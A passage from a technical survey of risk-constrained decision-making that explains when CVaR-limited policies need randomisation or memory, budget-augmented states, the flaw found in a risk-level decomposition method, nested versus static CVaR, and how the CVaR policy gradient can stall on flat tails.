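Limits on other measures of risk have the same effect. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives an example with two actions, one whose reward has a mean and variance of 0 and one whose reward has a mean and variance of 1. If the variance may not exceed 0.5, the only deterministic policy allowed is to take the first action, which earns nothing. A policy that takes the second action with probability $p$ has a mean reward of $p$ and a variance of $2p-p^2$, so it can take that action up to about 29% of the time.

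### Minimising CVaR alone needs no coin

If the only goal is the lowest possible CVaR, a coin toss never helps. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short proof. In terms of cost, it states that a policy's CVaR is the lowest value of $F(\eta)=\eta+\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)_+]/\alpha$. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be these functions for two policies with costs $C_1$ and $C_2$, and let a third policy follow the second with probability $q$ and the first otherwise. For any fixed threshold $\eta$, the average excess of the mixture is the weighted average of the two excesses, so its function is $(1-q)F_1(\eta)+qF_2(\eta)$. Writing $C_q$ for its cost,

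$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_q)=\min_\eta\big[(1-q)F_1(\eta)+qF_2(\eta)\big]\;\ge\;(1-q)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_1)+q\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_2).$$

As with pooled and per-prompt CVaR, the inequality holds because the left side has a single threshold and the right side has one for each policy. The right side is a weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, so it is at least as large as the smaller one. The mixture's CVaR therefore cannot be lower than that of the better policy.

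The same holds for mixtures of any number of policies. In a process with finitely many states, actions and steps, every randomised policy is such a mixture, since it could make all its random choices before the run begins and then follow the resulting deterministic plan. Some deterministic plan therefore has the lowest CVaR, although it may need to depend on what happened earlier in the run. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) reaches this conclusion for policies that learn from human preferences. It also fixes the threshold first, then uses the fact that the average shortfall is linear in the probability of each action.

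Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain the result by treating the toss as an extra source of risk, which could benefit a person who wanted to take risks. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses a version of CVaR in which a higher value means more risk-taking. It finds that a policy that maximises long-run CVaR may need to randomise in one state, but that minimising CVaR does not require randomisation.

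Combining CVaR with another measure can make randomisation useful even without an explicit limit. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) defines risk as the larger of two numbers: 0.8 times the mean cost plus 0.2 times CVaR at α = 0.1, and CVaR at α = 0.5. Keeping this risk low is much like meeting a limit on each number. In an example with two options, the first costs 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the second costs 1.4 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both have a risk of 1.4, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss has a risk of 1.2. The first option is high only on the first number and the second is high only on the second, so mixing them lowers the larger number.

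The proof also assumes that the probabilities are known. When they are not, and the decision-maker guards against the worst distribution that might be true, a random decision can beat every deterministic one. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, show that such problems exist for any risk measure that is averse to this ambiguity and meets a mild continuity condition. For instance, suppose an agent can send jobs to either of two servers, and one of them causes a harm of 1 on 5% of its jobs, but the agent does not know which. If the agent always uses the same server and that server is the faulty one, CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1. If it tosses a fair coin for each job, 2.5% of jobs cause harm whichever server is faulty, and CVaR is 0.5.

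### Mixing policies and combining payoffs

A policy that tosses a coin between two options follows only one of them on each run, so nothing offsets the loss if that option goes badly. Randomising therefore doesn't reduce risk in the way diversification does in finance, where an investor who splits money between two shares owns some of each, and a gain on one can offset a loss on the other.

Suppose two independent bets each pay 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, like action b. An investor who puts half the stake on each receives 10 with probability 0.81, 5 with probability 0.18 and nothing with probability 0.01. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% that pay nothing and 4 percentage points of those that pay 5, so the CVaR is 4. An investor who tosses a coin to choose one bet for the whole stake gets the same distribution as from a single bet, so the CVaR is 0.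 Křetínský and Meggendorfer's proof combines the two probability distributions, although their notation for a mixture, $\lambda X_1+(1-\lambda)X_2$, looks like a sum of payoffs. For an actual sum of payoffs, the inequality is reversed.

Mixing two policies can also produce one that is worse than either. At α = 0.2, actions a and b from the earlier example both have a CVaR of 5. For b, the worst fifth of runs consists of the 10% that pay nothing and another 10% that pay 10. Křetínský and Meggendorfer calculate that every mixture of the two actions has a CVaR below 5. A fair coin gives 3.75, and the minimum, about 2.8, comes from playing a one time in nine. In that mixture, runs that pay 5 replace all the runs paying 10 in b's tail, but most of the runs that pay nothing remain.

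If the limit is a CVaR of at least 5 at α = 0.2, always playing a and always playing b are both acceptable, but no mixture of the two is. The set of acceptable policies is therefore not convex, since a convex set would contain every mixture of its members. This could matter for training, which usually changes the probabilities of actions a little at a time. A policy that starts at a and gradually moves towards b has to break the limit on the way.

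### Several limits at once

A developer might want separate limits for different kinds of harm, such as lost data, leaked secrets and abusive text, each with its own score. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets all of these CVaR limits when the number of scores can grow with the problem.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause has three conditions and holds if at least one of them is met. They build a decision process that picks one variable at random and has the policy choose true or false for it. To stop the policy from choosing true on some runs and false on others, they attach payoffs like those of a and b to the two choices and set a CVaR limit that no mixture can meet. They adjust the CVaR level to allow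 for the runs that never reach that variable. After each choice, the process moves at random to one of the clauses that the choice satisfies, and further limits require it to reach every clause with positive probability. A policy that meets all the limits therefore gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

When a run's payoff depends on which final state it reaches, as it does here, an algorithm can check any number of limits on averages in polynomial time, as long as policies may randomise. But CVaR limits can rule out randomising, and the algorithm must then search among deterministic policies, which is hard.

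With one score, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Křetínský and Meggendorfer try each possible value at risk (VaR), solving a linear program for each, which also yields a policy that meets the limits if one exists. The VaR must be one of the payoffs, so there are only as many values to try as there are different payoffs. The method can handle limits on the mean, VaR and CVaR together. It still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of scores, but the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of scores. Ten scores with five grades each would give 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, combinations.

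These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that the hardness need not prevent practical use. Gaps between acceptable policies probably matter more to a developer, because they can affect even a problem with one limit and two actions.

### Two deterministic policies are enough

Although the acceptable policies under a CVaR limit need not form a convex set, the best one has a simple structure. In terms of cost, a policy's CVaR is at most $d$ if some threshold $\eta$ satisfies $F(\eta)\le d$. Rearranged, this condition is

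$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\le \alpha\,(d-\eta).$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the right-hand side is a constant and the left-hand side is the average amount by which costs exceed the threshold, so the CVaR limit becomes a limit on an average. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) rewrites the problem of minimising average cost under a CVaR limit in this way, with $\eta$ as an extra variable. In principle, a developer could solve the ordinary constrained problem for every $\eta$ and keep the best answer.

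A mixture of at most two deterministic policies is enough, and a plot shows why. For a fixed $\eta$, each deterministic policy is a point, with average excess on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so the randomised policies fill the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points. The limit is a vertical line, and acceptable policies lie on it or to its left. The highest acceptable point is either a corner of the polygon, which is a deterministic policy, or the point where the vertical line crosses an upper edge. Each edge joins two corners, so a policy at the crossing is a mixture of two deterministic ones. This is true for every $\eta$, including the best one.

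For actions a and b at α = 0.05, the best threshold is 5. Because these are rewards, the horizontal axis now shows the average amount by which payoffs fall short of 5. The average shortfall is 0 for a and 0.5 for b. Requiring a CVaR of at least 2 limits it to 0.15. Playing b 30% of the time reaches this limit exactly and gives the mean of 6.2 found earlier.

In a process with many steps, each of the two policies may need to keep track of the cost so far, and the system may need to store the result of the toss. Much the same argument applies with more CVaR limits, because once every threshold is fixed, $J$ limits on CVaR become $J$ limits on averages, for which a mixture of $J+1$ deterministic policies is enough. Finding the right combination of thresholds is the hard part.

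A developer could also replace the limit with a fixed weight on tail risk and maximise the mean plus $\lambda$ times CVaR, using the reward version of CVaR. The mean of a mixture equals the weighted average of the two means, and its CVaR is never higher than the weighted average of the two CVaRs. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, so randomisation is unnecessary. But replacing the limit can change which policy is best. In the example, always playing a scores $5+5\lambda$ and always playing b scores 9, so b is better when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and a is better when it is above. At exactly 0.8 both score 9, while the mixture that plays b 30% of the time scores only 7.8. No fixed weight therefore leads to this mixture, which has a mean of 6.2.

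If the developer also fixes the threshold at 5 and gives the resulting formula a penalty weight of 0.4, a, b and every mixture of them score 7. The best mixture is then tied for first place, but the penalty alone does not select it. The limit selects the 30% mixture, because always playing a leaves some of the permitted risk unused and playing b any more often would exceed the limit. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions and with the thresholds fixed, the right penalty weights give the same best value as the limits. It applies CVaR to the rewards of individual steps rather than to the total over a run.

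## Why harm that accumulates can require memory

The example with actions a and b involves a single decision, but an agent makes many in an episode, and the harm from them adds up. The best policy under a CVaR limit may then need memory, meaning any dependence on the past beyond the current state. It may have to remember the result of a coin toss, or how much harm the episode has already caused.

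### Remembering a coin toss

Křetínský and Meggendorfer repeat the choice between a and b at every step. Action a gives a reward of 5 and leaves the process where it is. Action b moves the process permanently, with probability 0.9 to a state that gives a reward of 10 at every step, and with probability 0.1 to a state that gives no reward. Runs never end, and a run's payoff is its long-run average reward per step. The policy must again achieve a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at α = 0.05.

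A policy that tosses a new coin at every step cannot meet both requirements. If it plays b 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of runs are still playing a after 500 steps, and eventually none are. One run in ten then has a return of 0, so the worst 5% of runs all return 0 and CVaR is 0. Playing b less often only delays this. A policy can meet both requirements, as in the version with one decision, if it tosses a coin once at the start and then plays a forever with probability 0.75 and b otherwise. To do this, it has to remember the result of the toss.

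Two memory states are enough here, and Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that two are always enough for limits on the mean, VaR and CVaR of one long-run average. Every run eventually settles in some group of states. In the first memory state, the policy moves around and decides at random whether to settle in the group it has reached. In the second, it stays in that group and collects the best average available there.

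This result assumes the policy can change its memory at random; without that, it may need far more memory. Suppose b moves the process only once in about a million tries (a probability of $2^{-20}$) and otherwise leaves it where it was. A deterministic policy can use the environment's randomness by trying b for a fixed number of steps and then playing a forever. For a quarter of runs to move, it must count to about 300,000. A policy that can randomise its memory could instead give up on b with a probability of three in a million after each failed try. Giving up is then about three times as likely as moving, so about a quarter of runs move without the policy having to count.

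The policy has to store the result of the toss because it faces the same choice repeatedly. If a run's payoff depends only on which final state it reaches, a policy without memory can randomise its choices and still reach each final state with the right probability. The proof assumes that every run reaches a final state or that no final state has a negative payoff. If CVaR is the only requirement, a deterministic policy without memory is enough for both kinds of payoff.

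### Remembering the harm so far

The harm an agent does in an episode usually depends on a running total, unlike either kind of payoff. This creates a different need for memory.

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first causes a harm of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second, the agent can work fast, which earns 1 and causes a harm of 1, or carefully, which earns nothing and causes no harm. The agent should earn as much as possible while keeping the CVaR of total harm at α = 0.5 no higher than 1.

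| Policy at the second step | Average earned | Average harm | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast half the time, at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always fast | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Fast only after a harmless first step | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast only after a harmful first step | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the agent works fast with probability $q$ after a harmful first step, the CVaR is $1+q$, no matter how often it works fast after a harmless one. The limit therefore requires $q=0$. A policy that ignores the first step, even a randomised one, has to use the same probability in both cases, so it can never work fast and earns nothing. A policy that remembers the first step can work fast whenever that step was harmless, and earns 0.5 on average.

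The policy with memory causes extra harm after a harmless first step. Always working carefully leaves half of all runs harmless, whereas this policy causes a harm of 1 on every run, doubling average harm from 0.5 to 1. CVaR stays the same because only the better half of runs got worse. Few developers would want an agent to treat good behaviour as an allowance for later harm, so they could add a limit on average harm. If the average may not exceed 0.75, the best policy works fast half the time after a harmless first step and never after a harmful one, so it needs both randomisation and memory.

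A limit on average harm would give no reason to remember the first step. Working fast adds 1 to the total whatever happened before, so only its frequency matters. Under an average limit of 1, working fast at random half the time is as good as working fast only after a harmless step. CVaR instead depends on how far the total exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which is 1 in this example. Working fast after a harmless first step raises the total from 0 to 1, which is within the threshold, but after a harmful one it raises the total from 1 to 2.

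### Adding a budget to the state

A policy does not have to remember everything that happened in order to minimise the static CVaR of a total cost. In addition to the current state, it needs only one number, as Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed. Their argument starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Both the policy and the threshold minimise the same quantity, so it is possible to choose the threshold last:

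$$\min_{\pi}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the inner problem is to minimise the average amount by which the total exceeds $\eta$. This is not yet an ordinary decision process, because the excess depends on the whole run. Bäuerle and Ott make it one by adding a budget $s$ to the state. The budget starts at $\eta$, and each cost $c$ reduces it:

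$$s_0=\eta,\qquad s_{t+1}=s_t-c_t.$$

At the end of the run, the policy receives a penalty of $(-s)_+$, the amount by which it exceeded its budget. (With a discount factor $\beta$, the update is $s_{t+1}=(s_t-c_t)/\beta$.) The state and remaining budget together are called the augmented state.

The next state and budget now depend only on the current ones and the action, so the standard method of working backwards applies. Starting at the last step, it finds the action with the lowest expected overspend for each combination of state and budget, then uses those results to do the same for the step before, and so on back to the start. Some single action is always at least as good as choosing between several at random, so a deterministic policy is optimal. Remembering more than the budget doesn't help, because two runs with the same state, step number and budget have the same possible futures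 and the same final penalty for each. The last task is to choose the best starting budget, which equals the VaR of the resulting policy. The proof requires bounded costs and some technical conditions that hold whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

The budget affects behaviour only while the run could still end either above or below it. Once the budget is negative, every further unit of cost adds one unit to the overspend, so the policy minimises expected cost, as a risk-neutral policy would. If the budget is larger than any cost that could still occur, the overspend is zero whatever the policy does, and all actions are equally good.

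In that case, a policy can do harm for no benefit and still have the lowest possible CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott give an example with two steps, where costs at the second step are multiplied by 0.4 and α is 0.5. After the first step, half the runs face an unavoidable cost of 1, and in the other half the policy can choose between a cost of 0 and a cost of 0.5. CVaR is 0.4 either way, because the runs with the unavoidable cost are the worst half. In one chapter of his thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) deals with such ties by choosing the policy with the best average among those with the lowest CVaR.

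Bäuerle and Ott also calculated the best policies for a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, with an 80% chance of winning each. At α = 0.877, the gambler should bet everything every time, and ends up with either 160 or nothing. At α = 0.025, the gambler should never bet. At α = 0.416, the best policy left an average of 9.63 in the worst 41.6% of simulated runs, while betting everything left nothing. The state includes the gambler's capital, which already reflects past gains and losses, so it contains the record that the policy needs. A language model's text so far may also contain such a record.

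When CVaR is a limit instead of the goal, the policy still needs both the budget and randomisation. As with a single limit on an average, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one augmented state. If the state also includes the step number, a run visits that state at most once, so the policy can randomise there without having to store the result.

### Computing with the budget

This method is still the usual one. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also adds the total cost so far to the state to handle static risk measures. But Bäuerle and Ott warn that the calculation is hard in practice. Testing each value of $\eta$ requires solving a whole decision process, and the function minimised over $\eta$ is not convex in general. The budget can also take any value in a continuous range, so even a process that starts with few states ends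 up with infinitely many unless the calculation rounds the budget to a grid.

Learning from experience is also difficult because the penalty comes only at the end of the run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty over the run without changing which policies are optimal. In terms of costs and without discounting, the penalty for each step is the amount by which it increases the overspend. Steps incur no penalty while the budget lasts. The step that exhausts the budget is penalised only for the part over it, and every later step is penalised for its full cost. The method learns the best action for every budget on the grid. Since choosing α amounts to choosing a starting budget, training once gives policies for all risk levels.

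### Tracking the risk level instead

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed adding a different number to the state, the current risk level. It always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to put on a grid than a budget. They built on a formula by Pflug and Pichler that calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy one step at a time. Ignoring the cost of the present step,

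$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid x)=\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\xi(x')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(x')}(C\mid x')\big],\qquad 0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1,$$

where $x$ is the present state and $x'$ the next one. This is the dual form of CVaR applied to a single step, with $\xi$ as the change of weights. The new risk level, $\alpha\xi(x')$, is the share of runs through $x'$ that end up in the worst fraction α. For the agent that always works carefully, it is 1 after a harmful first step, because all of those runs are in the worst half, and 0 after a harmless one.

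Chow and colleagues then let the policy choose the best action for each state and risk level. They claimed to prove that this gives the lowest possible CVaR and that one calculation covers every starting risk level. Other researchers adopted the method, for example to plan the motion of automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the proof was wrong and that the method can fail however fine the grid is.

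Their counterexample uses rewards, with α = 0.5. Runs start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the policy can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble for a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. If it plays safe, the worst half of runs all get 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, a fifth of all runs get −50 and the rest of the worst half get 10, so CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

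Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the dual form assigns to starting in state 1. The value of playing safe is $10-10\zeta$, which is lowest at $\zeta=1$, where it is 0. The value of gambling is the larger of $10-60\zeta$ and $90\zeta-50$, which is lowest at $\zeta=0.4$, where it is −14. The method of Chow and colleagues chooses the action after $\zeta$, so it plays safe when $\zeta$ is below 0.6 and gambles when it is above. The lowest value of the better action is 4, at $\zeta=0.6$. But $\zeta$ exists only in the calculation, and nothing in an actual run reveals it. A real policy has to choose its action first:

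$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\zeta}\;\theta_\pi(\zeta)=0\;<\;4=\min_{\zeta}\max_{\pi}\;\theta_\pi(\zeta),$$

where $\theta_\pi(\zeta)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ when state 1 has probability $\zeta$.

The formula still correctly gives the CVaR of a fixed policy that does not use the risk level. The error does not affect methods that track a budget, because they use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which minimises over both the policy and the threshold, and the order of the two minimisations does not matter. Hau and colleagues also found a correct method of the same kind for VaR, which involves two maximisations.

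Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examined a version of the counterexample with a third action in state 1. At α = 0.5, the third action is best, but the method chooses the safe one. The policy it finds takes the safe action in state 1 only when the risk level there is at most 0.5. But when it takes that action, every run through state 1 is in the worst half of outcomes, so the risk level should be 1. No assignment of risk levels meets both conditions, so the method overestimates the policy's CVaR.

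Godbout and Durand also show that better algorithms could not fully repair the method. In the same process, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 at a risk level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there, so no single deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all three. They advise training a separate policy for each level that matters. Tracking a budget avoids this conflict, which is why Muni and colleagues' method can cover all levels in one run.

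### Re-evaluating risk during a run

A policy that minimises static CVaR can seem to make the wrong choice halfway through a run. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with rewards and α = 0.1. In nine runs out of ten, the agent immediately receives a reward of 2. In the others, it reaches a second decision, between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise.

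Measured from the start, planning to gamble is better because the runs that reach the second decision are exactly the worst tenth, and the gamble raises their average from 0 to 0.7. But if the decision-maker reaches that point and applies α = 0.1 again to what remains, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the certain 0 looks better. This change of preference, called time inconsistency, leads the decision-maker to abandon the plan, and CVaR measured from the start falls from 0.7 to 0.

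The original plan is right if the goal is CVaR over whole runs. To follow it, the policy must evaluate the later choice by its average outcome, because every run that gets there is already in the tail. Bäuerle and Ott show that the original plan also stays optimal at every later step if the policy carries its remaining budget forward instead of applying α again. Muni and colleagues cite Lim and Malik's finding that some common methods that learn the whole distribution of returns produce policies that are optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

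### Nested CVaR

Nested CVaR avoids the inconsistency by changing the objective. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, a companion paper to Gagne and Dayan's, presents the two alternatives: *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) contrasts committing to the view from the start with evaluating risk again at every stage, taking later evaluations into account. The second approach gives

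$$V_t(x)=\min_{a}\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c_t+V_{t+1}(x')\big],$$

where $V_t(x)$ is the lowest nested risk from state $x$ at step $t$. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived equations of this kind for a broad class of risk measures. The best action depends only on the state and the step, so a deterministic policy without memory is optimal.

However, nested CVaR differs from static CVaR, which is the average over the worst fraction of runs. Rigter gives an example with two random steps and four equally likely outcomes. The two worst outcomes have costs of 4 and 2, so static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3. Nested CVaR is 4, because taking the worse half at each step leaves only the worst outcome. With twenty such steps and the same α, it would equal the cost of the worst run in about a million. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, minimising nested CVaR at α =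 0.1 means accepting a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

An interpretation from Chow and colleagues explains the difference, and it holds despite the error in their optimisation method. Static CVaR equals the average cost when an adversary can make bad transitions more likely, as long as no whole run becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. At α = 0.001, the adversary can make a run 1,000 times as likely, which, spread evenly over ten steps, roughly doubles the probability of each bad transition. Under nested CVaR, it can multiply probabilities by up to 1,000 at every step.

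Nested CVaR is often more cautious than static CVaR, but it is not always higher, so developers cannot use it as an upper bound. Suppose 5% of runs have a certain cost of 90, and the rest each have a 4% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise a cost of zero. At α = 0.05, the second group has a nested CVaR of 80, so the runs with a cost of 90 form the tail and the overall nested CVaR is 90. But 3.8% of all runs have a cost of 100, so the worst 5% consist of these and some of the runs with a cost of 90, which gives a static CVaR of 97.6.

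Nested CVaR also does not remove the need for memory when it limits harm and reward is scored separately. In the example with fast and careful work, suppose nested CVaR may not exceed 1. Working fast only after a harmless first step gives a total harm of exactly 1 on every run, which meets the limit. A policy that ignores the first step would break the limit if it ever worked fast. A developer can do without memory only by minimising nested CVaR itself or by combining reward and harm into one cost.

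### The worst steps in the long run

For a system that runs indefinitely, a developer could look at the worst individual steps instead of the worst runs. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) does this by replacing the cost $c$ of each step with

$$\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}(c-\eta)_+.$$

The threshold applies to each step separately, so earlier harm does not reduce the allowance for later steps. With $\eta$ fixed, the developer has an ordinary problem of minimising an average cost per step. A deterministic stationary policy, which follows the same rule at every step and needs no memory, is enough.

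*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* studies the opposite goal of making the best steps as good as possible. It proves that some stationary policy that randomises between at most two actions does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. The paper finds such a policy by solving two linear programs, and extends the result to a combination of CVaR and the mean. A limit on the long-run CVaR of individual steps can also require randomisation. With $\eta$ fixed, this limit becomes a limit on an average, and a stationary randomised policy is enough if no action permanently closes off part of the process. If an action does close off part of the process, as b does in the endless version of the choice between a and b, the policy may have to remember a coin toss.

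Measuring the CVaR of harm at individual steps removes the need to track past harm because it ignores whether harm accumulates within an episode. Suppose each episode has 100 steps. One agent causes a harm of 1 on a random 5% of steps. Another causes a harm of 1 on every step in 5% of episodes and none in the others. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of harm per step is 1 for both agents, but the CVaR of total harm per episode is about 10 for the first and 100 for the second.

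### What each objective requires

The table lists what an optimal policy may need under each objective. A policy "without memory" can still use the step number when runs have a fixed length.

| Objective | Randomisation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | No | None |
| Highest average reward, with a limit on average total cost | Yes | None |
| Limits on the mean and CVaR of a payoff set by the final state | Yes | None |
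| Limits on the mean and CVaR of a run's long-run average payoff | Yes | The result of a coin toss |
| Lowest static CVaR of total cost | No | Cost so far |
| Highest average reward, with a limit on the static CVaR of total cost | Yes | Cost so far |
| Lowest nested CVaR | No | None |
| Highest average reward, with a limit on nested CVaR | Yes | Cost so far |
| Lowest long-run CVaR of individual steps | No | None |
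| Highest long-run average reward, with a limit on the CVaR of individual steps | Yes | None, or a coin toss if some actions are irreversible |

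## Optimising a worst-fraction objective from samples

The calculations in the last three sections assumed known probabilities. In training, a developer has only sampled runs of the current policy and their scores. The usual way to lower tail risk from samples is the CVaR policy gradient, which estimates how a small change in the policy's parameters would change CVaR. Most papers on it work with returns, so the aim is to raise the average of the lowest returns.

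### The CVaR policy gradient

One update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy $N$ times and record the return $R_i$ of each run.
2. Sort the returns and take the $\alpha N$-th lowest as the threshold $\hat q$, an estimate of the value at risk (VaR).
3. Discard every run with a return above $\hat q$.
4. For each remaining run, find the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make its actions more likely. Multiply it by $R_i-\hat q$, average over the $\alpha N$ runs, and move the parameters a small step that way.

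As a formula, with $\theta$ for the parameters and $a_{i,t}$ and $s_{i,t}$ for the action and state at step $t$ of run $i$, the update direction is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le\hat q\}\,(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) credits this estimator to a 2015 paper by Tamar and colleagues. It follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for rewards, $\eta-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-R)_+]/\alpha$. Changing the policy also changes the best $\eta$, but the formula is flat in $\eta$ at its maximum, so the derivation can treat $\eta$ as fixed. The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which each run's score is $-(\eta-R)_+/\alpha$.

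The factor $R_i-\hat q$ is never positive, so an update only makes the actions of bad runs less likely. Good runs become more likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

With 1,000 runs and α = 0.01, step 3 keeps the ten runs with the lowest returns. The tenth-lowest return is the threshold, so that run gets a weight of zero and the other nine determine the update. At α = 0.001, the only run in the tail would set the threshold, so the update would always be zero.

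Because $\hat q$ comes from a finite sample, the estimate is also biased. The bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, but the proof assumes that returns vary continuously.

### Blindness to success and flat tails

Greenberg and colleagues found that the method can fail completely on a simple problem, the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes 32 points on average. This reduces the average return by 6.4 points per episode, which still leaves the short route with a better average than the long route, although the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

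Greenberg and colleagues trained an agent on 400 runs per update, using only the worst 5%, or 20 runs. At times the agent took the long route in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was ever among the worst 20, so the updates never used an example of the behaviour the agent needed to learn. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem blindness to success.

In most updates, the worst 20 runs had reached neither the guard nor the target, and each had a return of exactly −32. The threshold was therefore also −32, so $R_i-\hat q$ was zero for every run in the tail. Step 3 had discarded all the other runs, so the whole update was zero.

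They define a β-tail barrier as a policy whose lowest fraction β of returns all have the same value. If β is larger than α, training can move again only if some batch happens to put its threshold above the barrier. Their theorem bounds the probability that this happens in any of the next $n$ updates:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{escape within } n \text{ updates})\;\le\; n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

Training can escape only if a batch contains so few runs from the barrier that they no longer fill its worst fraction α. On average, these runs make up a fraction β of the batch. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of such a shortfall to $e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. Otherwise the update is zero, so the next batch comes from the same policy and has the same small chance of a shortfall. Adding these chances over $n$ updates gives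 the bound.

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, β reached 0.9. The bound on this chance is weak when the barrier is barely wider than the tail, and at β = 0.06 it already exceeds 1 for two updates. Larger batches tighten the bound because they estimate the threshold more accurately, so collecting more data does not make escape easier. Starting from an ordinarily trained policy doesn't help in the maze either, since that policy takes the short route.

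Flat tails are likely whenever scores take only a few values, as harm grades do. The yes-or-no harm score discussed earlier is an extreme case, and its CVaR has no gradient once more than a fraction α of runs are harmful.

### Changing the data or the policy

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. The first is to tighten the risk level gradually. At update $m$ of $M$, training uses

$$\alpha_m=\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\Big),$$

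which starts near 1, where every run counts, and reaches the target after 80% of training. No barrier can be wider than the tail at the start, and by the time the tail is narrow, the policy should have moved away from the flat region.

The other remedy is to sample hard conditions more often, using the cross-entropy method. It requires a simulator with adjustable settings, such as how often the guard appears and how much it charges. After each batch, the sampler shifts its distribution towards the settings of the worst runs. To correct for the oversampling, each run gets a weight equal to the probability of its settings under the original distribution divided by their probability under the new one. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the hard conditions change as the policy does. If the sampler could draw exactly from the worst fraction α, the variance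 of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value.

In the maze, the agent learned the short route with gradual tightening alone, and still failed to learn the long one with hard sampling alone. It learned the long route when the two were combined. Exact weights would cancel the oversampling on average, so some of this benefit may come from Greenberg and colleagues limiting the weights to between 1/5 and 5.

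A second test used a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car. The car makes an emergency stop in about 4% of episodes, and α was 0.01. The combined method cut the CVaR of cost by 28% compared with the baselines, and it avoided the rare accidents that still occurred after ordinary training. Training with the plain CVaR gradient gave a worse CVaR than ordinary training. In a third test, allocating servers to user requests, the agent trained with the plain gradient kept eight servers running at all times. The agent trained with the combined method kept five and added more when demand peaked.

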